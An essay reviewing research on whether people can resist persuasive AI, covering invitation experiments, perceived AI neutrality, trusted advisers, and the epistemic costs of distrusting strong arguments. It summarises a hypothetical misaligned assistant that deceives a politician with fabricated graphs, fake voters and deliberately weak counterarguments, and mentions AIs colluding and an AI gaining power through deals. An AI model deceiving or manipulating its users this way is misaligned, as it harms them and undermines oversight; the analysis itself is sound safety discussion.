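The two Meta advertisements are weak evidence that indifference is one reason people don't engage. Chen and colleagues spent $3.63 on advertising per conversation when they offered participants no payment and $0.94 when they offered $1, so each advertising dollar bought almost four times as many conversations. People who thought the chatbot could talk them into nearly anything would presumably want more than a dollar to take the risk. But the researchers ran one advertisement after the other instead of assigning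 them randomly, and almost 99 percent of the people who saw the paid offer still ignored it.

A campaign could learn much more by randomly varying its invitation. It could tell different voters that:

- a human volunteer will answer their questions about the election;
- an AI will answer their questions;
- an AI will answer their questions and argue for a candidate;
- an AI will do both, and has changed the minds of 1 in 5 people who talked to it.

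If all four invitations got equally few replies, the likely reason would be indifference. Fewer replies to the AI than to the volunteer would suggest that people avoid AI, and a further drop when the message states that the AI will argue for a candidate would suggest that they avoid persuasion. If people refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI, replies should drop again when they learn the AI's success rate, although curiosity could also increase replies.

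The test would have to be large because so few people reply. A campaign would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the reply rate from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Groups of that size would be small for an organisation that texts a million voters.

Researchers could also offer people different amounts of money to talk to an AI for ten minutes. People who fear its persuasive skill should want more money as its success rate rises, while people who are just busy should want about the same payment regardless. This would measure reluctance even among people who eventually agree, whereas reply rates show only whether people agree.

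### Believing that an AI is neutral

People are often less guarded against an AI's arguments than against a person's. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message opposing their view, such as a case against vaccination for people who favoured it. Everyone read the same text, but some thought an AI had written it and others thought a person had.

People who thought an AI had written a message were more open to it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* also reports that, in the third of four experiments, people were more willing to share opposing arguments and look for more information about them when they attributed the arguments to an AI.

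Tormala explains that people think an AI knows a great deal, isn't inherently biased and isn't trying to persuade them. Each of these beliefs made people more willing to engage. The results therefore don't contradict the refusal claim, which is about people who know that an AI is trying to persuade them. They suggest that many people assume it isn't, and that a persuasive AI that doesn't disclose its purpose will benefit from this assumption.

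The assumption fails to distinguish the chatbot from whoever is using it. A candidate for Congress who writes a chatbot's instructions stands to gain from persuading voters, even though the chatbot itself does not.

Tomaino's participants had a different reason for lowering their guard. They saw no point in arguing with something whose position seemed fixed, so they kept listening but gave up arguing back, which is one of the main ways warned audiences protect themselves. Tomaino expects this to matter in everyday choices, such as what to buy and where to travel.

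Telling people an AI's purpose should correct the belief that it is neutral but might strengthen the belief that its position is fixed. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions argued back more, so the first effect seems to have mattered more than the second there.

The vaccine sceptics in Ballot and colleagues' study thought an AI less neutral than a human. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that voters became significantly more distrustful when researchers from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to campaign videos, some real and some fake. But a disclaimer on a video suggests that the events in it may never have happened, which is a stronger reason for distrust than learning that an AI wrote an argument.

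Hedrih adds that participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments knew they were taking part in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would in an election. If so, people's openness to AI could fade as they get used to chatbots run by campaigns and companies.

### An adviser that is usually right

People seek out general-purpose assistants, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to interrupt them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT, Gemini and four other chatbots already had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Someone who consults an assistant every day gives it the attention that campaigns struggle to get, so the attention bottleneck that Simon and Tadepalli describe gives little protection against such an assistant.

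*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical persuasive AI assistant that works for a politician. She trusts it because it has been right before. She once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant tries to convince her that her longtime adviser is undermining her, which is false.

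The evidence arrives over a month. Her chief of staff says the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank publishes graphs, fabricated by the AI, showing that his foreign policy advice was poor. Voters, some of whom don't exist, send angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the case in his defence, it gives her the weakest arguments.

The essay argues that a politician could not easily protect herself by distrusting the AI, because its advice is otherwise so good that politicians who distrust it would work more slowly and lose to rivals who don't. The same pressure would apply to a company, and it would grow as the AI became more useful. Suppose an assistant's advice is worth £200,000 a year to a firm, and one successful lie would cost the firm £500,000. The firm gains on average by using the assistant unless the chance of such a lie is above 40 percent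 a year. If the advice were worth £400,000, that threshold would rise to 80 percent.

However, the firm can accept routine advice and check the few decisions that could ruin it. If checks costing £20,000 a year catch most serious lies, the firm keeps most of the benefit at much less risk. Being deceived also makes a firm less competitive, so the most trusting firms won't necessarily win.

Checking works only if the other sources are independent. In an example with invented numbers, the politician starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that her adviser is disloyal, then receives six reports, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Her estimate should rise to 88 percent if the reports are independent, but only to 3 percent if they all repeat a single report. The AI in the story succeeds because she counts its claims several times, and refusing to talk to it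 wouldn't have kept those claims out of her inbox.

A second AI from another company could help by arguing the adviser's side. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* questions this, because the second AI would have to be willing and able to expose the lie. The two AIs might also collude, or the politician might pick whichever one she prefers. But Costello and colleagues' experiments give some reason for hope, because a corrective conversation more than undid the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. The politician would still have to think of asking for such a conversation.

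A comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares AI advisers to human technical experts, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians listen to these experts without fully trusting them, so the experts have some influence but aren't extremely persuasive. The commenter makes an exception for AIs that are superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. That exception covers much of the original scenario, in which AIs outperform humans at every task a human could do remotely.

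Barnes's evolutionary argument applies only to short talks with untrusted strangers. Ancestors who ignored proven advisers would presumably have done badly. Barnes separately described a moderately persuasive assistant, which is reliable on everyday matters that its user can check. It counts as moderately persuasive if there is about an even chance that the user comes both to consider it more reliable than friends on questions they can't check and to let it filter the information they receive.

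### Deals that people have good reason to accept

An AI might not need to lie to persuade people. The simplest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find many actions that would benefit both them and itself. It would resemble a market maker, a trader who buys from anyone who wants to sell, sells to anyone who wants to buy, and keeps a small margin on each trade.

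Lyndon Johnson gained influence in the United States Senate in a similar way during the 1950s, as the biographer Robert Caro describes. As Democratic leader he had little formal authority, but he arranged swaps of committee seats that gave senators seats they valued more. Many senators disliked or distrusted him but dealt with him anyway because he could get them what they wanted.

People could know exactly what a persuasive AI was doing and still have no reason to refuse its deals, even when each deal makes the AI more powerful. Suppose an AI offers each of 1,000 people a deal worth £100 to them, but every deal harms all 1,000 by 20p each because they lose a little control over their future. Anyone who accepts gains £100 and adds only 20p to their own losses. If everyone accepts, the harm to each person adds up to £200, leaving them £100 worse off than if nobody had accepted. Someone who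 refuses alone gives up £100 and still suffers almost all of the harm.

In this example, refusing is rational for the group but not for any individual in it. To refuse together, people would need a law or an enforceable agreement, but the AI might offer lawmakers good deals too. The example also counts against the concealment claim, because the AI persuades everyone with true information about a real benefit.

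Competition would limit the danger if several AIs offered similar deals, since people could choose the one that took the smallest share. But an AI with a small lead might use its gains to learn more about people and find better deals, until no rival could match it.

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks some fears about persuasive AI are overblown, but worries that it may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss moral and political questions. One person's refusal to use a chatbot would do little to prevent this, because other people would keep repeating its arguments.

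### Qualities that fail to arouse suspicion

People refuse a persuader only if something makes them suspicious, and Maynard (2026) suggests in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that AI assistants may not arouse suspicion. Maynard builds on the theory of epistemic vigilance and stresses that people provisionally accept what they hear unless they notice a reason to doubt it.

Some qualities in people are useful evidence because they are hard to produce. Someone who speaks fluently about tax law has probably studied it, and someone who spends an hour helping a stranger probably means well. A language model can be fluent about things it gets wrong, and it can be patient with almost no effort. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals". The model's fluency and helpfulness are real, but they aren't evidence of knowledge and good intentions as they would be in a person.

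People have learned to discount what advertisers say because advertisers obviously want a sale. An assistant has no visible stake in whether its users believe it, so they lack the usual cue for suspicion. Users may also ask the assistant whether an argument is sound, and so rely on it for the judgement that was supposed to protect them.

Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that no study has tested it directly. It concerns assistants that developers design to be useful and doesn't address deliberate manipulation. But a manipulator could use the same kind of assistant, and its fluency and patience would reassure people just as well.

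The hypothesis has limits. Maynard expects people to be more vigilant when they are told that an AI may be misleading them, when they know that a decision is important, or when they can compare the AI's answers with other sources. Consistent with this, warnings about a political chatbot's purpose made people harder to persuade. Warnings may do less to counter the effect of fluency, since Maynard cites research in which fluent statements still seemed truer after an explicit warning.

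Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable. They use AI more, are more confident that they would notice an error, and may be better at justifying beliefs they got from an AI. If that is right, the people best able to understand the argument for refusing may be among the least likely to act on it. But experience could also teach them where AI goes wrong, and nobody has yet found out which effect is larger.

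People can also become more vigilant. They became sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn not to take an AI's fluency as evidence that it is right. They would learn fastest where mistakes are obvious, as when a recipe fails, and slowest on questions such as whether a policy will work.

### The cost of distrusting strong arguments

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* describes the drawbacks of distrusting every strong argument that could have come from an AI, as a cautious person might decide to do. The paper argues that AI will probably become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, and that its arguments will then weaken people's justification for any belief they formed by listening to arguments.

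Philosophers call this *undercutting*. If a wall looks red and someone then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is. The refusal claim's premise that a skilled source's case is weak evidence relies on the same reasoning, but the paper applies that reasoning to arguments in general.

Suppose a reader comes across 50 strong arguments, of which 40 support true conclusions and 10 support false ones. A conclusion backed by a strong argument is then 80 percent likely to be true. AI systems then add 200 strong arguments, half for true conclusions and half for false ones. Now 140 of the 250 arguments support true conclusions, so that probability drops to 56 percent. If the reader can't tell which arguments came from an AI, she has to trust the original 50 less as well. Declining to chat with AI systems doesn't help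 her, because their arguments also reach her through articles, colleagues and friends.

If she ignores all strong arguments, as Alexander does in fields he doesn't know, she keeps her mistaken beliefs along with her correct ones. If she listens selectively, she risks what the paper calls motivated reasoning, because she can always find an impressive argument for what she already believes and dismiss the arguments against it as the work of AI.

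The loss is smaller if she can find out how a source behaves. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it remained good at refuting conspiracy theories but became much worse at promoting them. A strong argument from a system verified to have such a restriction would still be good evidence, so she would learn more by checking which systems have one than by distrusting all strong arguments equally.
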